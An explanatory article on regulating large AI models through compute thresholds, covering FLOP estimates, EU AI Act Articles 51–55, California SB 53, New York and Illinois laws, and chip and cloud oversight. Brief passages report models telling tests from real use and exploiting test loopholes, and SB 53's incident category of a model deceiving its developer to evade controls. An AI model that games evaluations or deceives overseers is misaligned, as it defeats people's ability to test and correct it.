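# Governing the risks of larger AI models: compute thresholds, data rules, developer oversight and sector regulation

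## Why regulators look at model size

An AI model is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in older software. The largest models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields, and serve as the base for thousands of other products. For about a decade, developers improved them mainly by making them bigger, with more data and more computing power, so governments have had to decide whether size itself should bring legal duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes a special level of risk once a model's training passes 10^25 arithmetic operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties at 10^26. Other laws and proposals target chips, companies, data, uses, or the speed at which models grow.

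### What "size" measures

A modern language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. Those strengths are the model's parameters, also called weights. Developers set the parameters using training data, mostly text from the web, which they split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pre-training, the longest stage, the network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference between the prediction and the real token. Post-training adapts the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

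Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which here means a total count rather than a rate per second. Inference compute is the computing power the finished model uses each time it runs.

Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

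### Why developers kept scaling

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each network's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text that it did not meet in training. Loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute grew, provided that a shortage of the other ingredients did not hold it back. For compute, the curve is

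L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive: ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Doubling the parameters, with ample data, multiplies it by 0.95. The network's shape mattered much less. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

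This pattern comes from experiments, and nobody has derived it from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local fit whose slope can differ between regimes, and adds a floor below which loss cannot fall. Still, the pattern held well enough that a developer could train a few small models, extend the curve, and forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it.

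Compute is attractive to regulators because developers can estimate it before a training run starts, and because it correlates with loss, a general measure of model quality. But loss is a model's average prediction error over all kinds of text, so its relationship with compute doesn't show when a particular skill will appear. Researchers also dispute whether dangerous abilities arrive suddenly and how far better algorithms have weakened the link between compute and ability.

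Parameters are easier to count than compute, but they turned out to be a poor guide. Kaplan and colleagues' fits implied that a developer with a bigger compute budget should spend most of it on a bigger network. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams have confirmed the equal growth, although one of them found that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens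 to parameters.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models cost less to run. The annex to guidelines from the European Commission (2025) includes an unnamed model with 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The smaller model used about 40% as much training compute as GPT-3, but a law based on parameter count would have treated the two as very different because GPT-3 is almost 300 times larger.

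### Working out the number

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who counted the operations per parameter for each token. The network processes a token using one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4. The estimate leaves out some work that depends on the length of the text in view, but this is a small share of the total for large networks.

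Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download in July 2024. The model is a convenient example because Meta's paper about it, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives both inputs (405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens).

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold with the same network.

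In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

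One can also calculate the total without knowing the network's design, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's annex gives the example of a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and half utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%.

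### Risks from what a model can do

The claim that bigger models are riskier combines two concerns. One is that a capable model can be dangerous in the hands of one person, and the other is that a widely used model, even an unremarkable one, can do harm because so many people and products rely on it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers both. The extract in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, refers to "high-impact capabilities" and to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The distinction matters because a measure that identifies one group of models can easily miss the other.

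Cyberattacks are the clearest example of risk from capability. Finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in, so training a model to program better also tends to make it better at hacking, even if the developer doesn't intend this. According to a 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a legal article site, the strength of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in security appears to stem from its general ability with complex software, and Anthropic limited access to vetted partners to reduce misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal and state-linked groups already use such systems. They leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

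The argument about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply expertise a novice lacks. Much of the relevant knowledge is in print, but a novice cannot easily assemble it or work out why a procedure failed. A model good enough to help a working biologist with a failed experiment might help the novice too. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back.

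Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Scale matters here because more capable models can carry out longer tasks as agents, using tools with little supervision, so people have fewer chances to catch an error before it does damage. Testing also gets harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a developer can miss a dangerous ability before release. They judged that systems at the time could not yet cause loss of control, but their evidence stops at December 2025, so the judgement does not cover later models.

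### Risks from data and reach

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), an early academic critique of ever larger language models, objected to their training data. It argued that developers were collecting more text than anyone could examine, and that the quantity of text did not make it representative. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. A later investigation of that dataset found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned.

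Filtering brings its own errors. The makers of one large dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 forbidden words. That removes pornography, but Bender and colleagues pointed out that it also removes some of the text from online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves.

Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for a dataset that nobody documented at the start and that has since become too big to document. They proposed that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as the budget covers. Meta did the opposite with Llama 3, training it on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 50 times the 300 billion used for GPT-3. It used automatic classifiers for much of the sorting, and trained some of them on labels generated by Llama 2, its previous model. Bender and colleagues also argued that language models do not understand language at all. That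 claim is far more contested, but their complaint about data does not depend on it.

Compute is an awkward proxy for this problem. The 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's annex was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, yet its training compute is far below both the 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operation thresholds. The harm from hidden bias also depends largely on how many people use the model.

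The concern about dependence is entirely about how widely a model is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes foundation models (large models that others build on) as costly to produce and able to power many applications. The high cost keeps the number of leading developers small, so many products rest on a few models, and a security hole or systematic error in one model appears in all the products built on it at once. The Mondaq commentary compares such a model to a jet engine that manufacturers can fit to many kinds of aircraft, civilian and military. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of Bengio and colleagues' survey.

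That argument depends on how widely a model is used, so it would cover a mediocre model that every bank used for customer service but not a highly capable one that never left its developer's offices. Bommasani and colleagues therefore list the number of users, alongside compute, as a possible legal threshold.

### What "larger" means now

Until recently, a larger model meant a larger pre-training run. Bengio and colleagues write that developers still train bigger models, but that a growing share of the improvement comes from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Reasoning models are the main product of this shift. They write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training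 process rewards successful attempts.

Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, though the 6ND estimate for pre-training does not include it. Chains of thought add to inference compute. Running a network takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a network of Llama's size uses roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. If it writes 50,000 tokens of working where it once wrote a 500-token answer, the inference compute for that answer rises a hundredfold and its quality may well rise too, but the training compute does not change.

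In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for privately generating training text, even text the developer discarded. It excludes the compute used to create the teacher, so a student can have a low official total even though its abilities took a great deal of computing to create.

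Distillation needs a teacher model, though, and cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing one. Frontier models have continued to require large training runs, the largest of which probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Training compute still separates the most expensive projects from the rest, but it has become much less useful for ranking the models below that level.

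### What a rule can act on

The training run is only one point at which a government can intervene. The table lists the main points, and several laws combine two or more of them.

| Target | What a rule aimed at it controls |
|---|---|
| Training run | The testing, reporting and safeguards that a developer owes once one model's training compute passes a set amount |
| Hardware | Who may buy, own or rent the advanced chips that large training runs need |
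| Developer | How a company above a certain revenue or research budget manages risk across all its models |
| Data | What may go into training, how developers document it, and who may obtain it |
| Use | What a product may do in a field such as medicine or lending, whatever model is inside it |
| Pace | How quickly, or how far, developers may go on scaling |

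## Laws triggered by the size of a training run

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in July 2023, and a US executive order used the same number by the end of October. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the idea came partly from within the industry. Since then, the EU, three American states and South Korea have written a compute figure into their rules, but the consequences of crossing it differ considerably between them.

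### The case for counting compute

Anderljung and colleagues argue that a regulator who waits for a finished model will sometimes be too late. Dangerous abilities can emerge in training without the developer expecting them, and once a model is on sale nobody can reliably stop every user from misusing it. Copies can also spread, through theft or open release, faster than anyone can respond. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that they know of no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model will be dangerous. The amount of compute a developer plans to use is one of the few relevant facts available at that stage.

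In their 2023 proposal, Anderljung and colleagues put the 10^26 figure in an appendix as one of several options and declined to recommend any of them. They were firmer that models below the threshold should be clearly exempt, so that academics and small companies would not have to wonder whether the rules covered them. On this view, much of a threshold's value is the certainty it gives to developers below it.

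*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. Heim and Koessler, who both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, argue that compute correlates with ability, costs little to calculate and is hard for developers to cheat on. A company can stay under a benchmark score by making its model do badly on that benchmark, but to stay under a compute threshold it has to use less compute, which produces a weaker model if the methods are the same. A cloud company can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

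A developer that knows a training run will be large can also protect the weights against theft from the first day. Test scores and user numbers become available too late for that.

Cost also makes it unlikely that a university or start-up would carry out a training run of 10^26 operations by accident. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run cost about $70 million in chip rental in 2024, and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. They call their rental price optimistic, and they leave out staff and earlier experiments. The argument is much weaker at 10^25, and it weakens every year because the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. On that trend, the $7 million run would cost about half as much by mid-2026.

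Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each link is loose. They argue that the cruder a metric is, the lighter the duties it triggers should be. Compute should therefore trigger light duties, such as telling the government that a model exists and testing it. The developer's safeguards should then depend on the test results. They would let a few precautions apply automatically, provided that the developer can drop them if the tests show they were unnecessary.

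Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a fuller assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act classifies online platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute, because biased hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

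Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter of this kind, because they result in extra paperwork and testing for a company. Missing a dangerous model is more serious. Some critics argue that compute tracks risk too poorly even for a first filter. They include Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" with 23 others.

Heim and Koessler, who defended compute thresholds, wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Their position was reasonable in early 2024, but reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so a count that leaves it out would miss a growing share of the compute. The EU and California both count it. Heim and Koessler's other objection, that developers update models often and would have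 to keep recalculating the total, still has some force.

### The 2023 order and its successors

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order did not ban any model or require a licence, so it came close to the pure filter that Heim and Koessler describe.

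At first, few if any companies had to report a finished model. The largest model of 2023 in the data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration had also issued an export-control rule in its last days, the AI Diffusion Framework, which applied a threshold of 10^26 operations to "controlled models". The Commerce Department abandoned that rule in May 2025.

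State laws kept the 10^26 threshold. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with that threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law with the same threshold, and New York and Illinois followed. In the meantime, the EU had written a threshold ten times lower into binding law.

### How the EU regime works

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use rather than model size, so a tool for screening job applicants faced strict rules and a spam filter did not. That left a gap for models that customers could put to thousands of uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues that negotiators had noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT appeared. He has a stake in this account, since his employer, the Future of Life Institute, had pressed for a change in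 2021, but the dates support him, as the Council presidency raised the idea of separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021. The final deal, in December 2023, put basic duties on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rough test for the lower tier. A model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

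Article 51 of the Act defines the upper tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also place a model in this tier by its own decision.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the condition because, according to Recital 112, they allocate compute before training starts and can know then that a run will cross the threshold. A developer planning a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would know before training that it will pass 10^25, and the two weeks would start when it knew.

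In the same notification, the provider can contest the label by showing that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean that it poses no systemic risk. One available argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The option to contest may matter more over time, because the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the best models while the 10^25 figure stays the same. A model just over the threshold was near the frontier in 2023 and could be far behind it now. Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

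The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the types of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission can consider the number of individual users as well. These user counts can address the concern about dependence on a widely used model, which a compute threshold would miss. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

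The duties build up in layers. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Open-source models escape some of these requirements, but not if they have systemic risk. *Article 55* then adds four duties for the upper tier:

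- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

The duty to mitigate goes further than a requirement to disclose, but the Act does not prescribe particular safeguards for models that cross the 10^25 threshold. The steps a provider must take depend largely on the risks it finds, which is roughly the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommend.

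A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidance sets the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would need to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its own, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains most of the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, with nearly a thousand participants by Uuk's count, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or in some other way. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

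Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that explains how it will find, judge and reduce systemic risks, and decides who is responsible for them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that cannot get chips to run its tests will find few of the risks.

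The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, which the Act requires only "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

*European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, notes that the signatories' names were published. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had all signed by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate instead of following a route the Commission has already accepted.

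The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

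### Has the Commission moved the line?

It has not. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25, and the EU was still using that figure in early December.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical change makes that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. They normally have three months to object, so even an uncontroversial change takes a while. According to Recital 111, the threshold is "initial" and expected to change over time.

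An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

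Adjusting the threshold is difficult partly because there are good arguments for both lowering and raising it. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the threshold and that experience may show that models of this size do little harm. Article 51 mentions both algorithms and hardware efficiency without giving either priority.

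### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws require less than the EU does and cover fewer companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that legislatures risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It has companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and gives government bodies some means of checking the companies' claims.

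The laws classify developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, and has heavier duties. California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those in the original run.

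| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish reports on new models; file a disclosure statement with a new state office |
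| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue test also protects small developers. In California, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so there is little to enforce a smaller company's duties.

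SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents that a company must report include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many worrying events, such as a theft of weights that injures nobody, would fall outside these definitions.

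Illinois' SB 315 has the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million test, and adds an audit requirement that California and New York lack. The audit addresses a weakness in California's approach, under which the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the framework it wrote for itself, but must first find out about the breach. Whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, may help, but an audit makes someone responsible for checking. It will accomplish little if the framework is too vague to test against, though, and Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to settle.

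The states have no equivalent of the Commission's power to change the threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year from 2027 and makes recommendations, but only the legislature can change the number. California officials also cannot designate a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if it proves unusually capable or widely used.

South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Act's implementing decree sets the figure. Only developers of systems at or above that scale have to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and maintain a process for responding to safety incidents.

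### One model under each law

Suppose a company with $600 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same amount as Gemini Ultra. Training a network with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about that much compute. The company sells the model in Europe, the United States and South Korea, and has never used more compute on a training run.

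In the EU, the training run is five times the compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which applies regardless of the company's revenue. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass the threshold, probably before training begins. Once it has placed the model on the market, it must meet the documentation and copyright duties of Article 53 and the testing, mitigation, reporting and security duties of Article 55. It also needs a representative in the EU if it has no base there. A serious breach could bring a fine of $18 million (3% of its turnover) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

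The company could try to rebut the presumption. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so this model used less than half the compute of the biggest ones. That alone would not be enough, because an efficient developer can train a more capable model with the same compute. Test results showing that the model is clearly behind the leaders would be stronger evidence.

The model triggers none of the frontier duties in California, New York or Illinois because it used half the necessary compute. The company passes the $500 million revenue test, but that test only separates large frontier developers from small ones, and this company is not a frontier developer. South Korea's safety duties do not apply either, and the company would have had nothing to report under the 2023 executive order's general threshold.

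If the company in the example used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and California would treat it as a large frontier developer. The company would then need a published framework, a report on the model, and a way to get incident reports to the state within 15 days. If its revenue were $400 million, it would still have to file the basic report and the incident reports, but it would not need a framework.

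Or suppose the company had already trained a different model with 2 × 10^26 operations. That model would make it a large frontier developer, and its framework would have to cover its frontier models. But the model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still fall below the definition, so the company could release it without the report California requires for a new frontier model, even if it were newer and more capable than the larger one.

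### How many models will cross each line

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold at the end of 2028. Their figures date from April 2025.

| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning start with the total computing the world will devote to AI. One estimate, based on chip supply and the share of chips going to AI, has it growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. Another, based on past training runs, has it growing by a factor of 6.3. They give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which produces growth by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They then assume that 40% of the computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for public release, and 30% in the following two years. The rest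 goes to running models and to experiments.

Next they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received, as a group, roughly ten times as much compute. So each tenfold band of model size contained roughly the same number of models. Less than one full band lies above the EU line when the largest run is at 5 × 10^25, but almost three do when the largest run is a hundred times bigger. The number of new models over a fixed line therefore rises each year even if the industry releases no more models than before.

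These are counts of models, not of legal obligations. Some models never go on sale in the EU or the United States, and the AI Act may not cover certain image and video generators. But the forecast also leaves out companies that become providers by modifying a model. The underlying database, from the research group Epoch AI, includes only notable models, so it probably misses some smaller ones, which matters more at 10^25 than at 10^26.

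The forecast's most doubtful assumption is that developers will keep dividing compute as they did up to 2023. If companies prefer smaller models that spend longer reasoning before they answer, fewer models will cross 10^26 than the forecast implies. The number that will cross the lower EU threshold looks safer to predict. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

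Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which catches any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This gives regulators a much steadier workload, with a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. But it removes some of the certainty that made compute an attractive measure, because developers would have to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which rivals often keep secret, to find out whether the law applied to their own. A model also does not become safer because another developer has trained a bigger one. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested the opposite adjustment, a threshold that falls by formula as algorithms improve. Lowering the threshold would let the law keep catching models of the same ability, but a regulator would have to raise it over time to keep its workload constant.

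## Overseeing chips, data centres and cloud providers

Every compute threshold depends on a figure that the developer calculates. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on such figures and have no independent technical means of checking them or of confirming that developers have disclosed every relevant run. One response is to monitor physical inputs instead, since the companies that sell or rent chips, buildings and electricity keep their own records.

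### Why hardware is easier to watch than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, whose 19 authors included several OpenAI employees. They argue that computing power has four properties that data, algorithms and finished models mostly lack.

Large training runs are detectable because they need so many chips. Suppose a developer uses Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed, as in the European Commission's worked example. A run of 10^26 operations would then keep about 26,000 chips busy for 90 days. Electricity companies already meter sites of that size, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre.

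Compute is excludable, meaning a seller or government can keep someone from having it. A chip can be in only one company's data centre at a time. But anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a set of model weights can copy it at almost no cost, and the original owner can't take it back.

Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the bandwidth of the links between them. They have no comparable way to measure the skill of a company's engineers, which also matters a great deal to what the company can build.

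Finally, a handful of companies control the supply. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for making the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so new suppliers can't enter quickly. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. A government that can influence these companies can therefore influence almost every large training run in the world.

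Sastry and colleagues also argue against relying only on rules about how people use AI. A finished model runs on far less hardware than it took to train, so a regulator can find the cluster that trained it much more easily than the computers that later run copies. A model could also do harm inside the company that made it, before any customer has used it. Sastry and colleagues do not endorse particular measures, and they differ on which, if any, would be desirable.

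### How ready the tools are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not tests on chips, and used the more cautious source where sources disagreed. The table shows the ratings alongside the legal status of the main proposals.

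| Mechanism | Who reports what to whom | Status in early December 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Data centres tell chip suppliers who owns and controls their customers; suppliers keep the records for the US Commerce Department | US law, for data centres abroad that might serve companies from China and other restricted countries | Near-term |
| Reports of large training runs | Developers tell a regulator about a run; cloud providers could confirm the chip-hours | Developer reports are law in the EU; the US order that covered cloud providers is no longer in force | Deployable now |
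| Registers | Owners tell a government which chips they hold and how much power they use | Malaysia has announced disclosure duties; a global chip register is a proposal | Near-term for chips |
| Export controls | Exporters apply to the Commerce Department for a licence and name the buyer | US law | Deployable now |
| Location checks | Software reports where a chip is to its owner or maker, who can show the Commerce Department | Nvidia requires it of some customers; a US bill would make tracking compulsory | Near-term in software; hardware versions need research |
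| Attestation | The chip produces a signed record of what it ran, for a regulator to verify | Research | Requires research and development |

### What cloud providers already know

Cloud providers bill by the chip and the hour, so their accounts hold most of what a regulator would need to estimate training compute, including the type of chip, the number used and the hours of use. Researchers have also built classifiers that distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who do.

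Such records could show that a large run is under way, roughly how large it is and who is paying, but not what the model is for or whether it is dangerous. Each provider also sees only its own share of a customer's computing, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report it.

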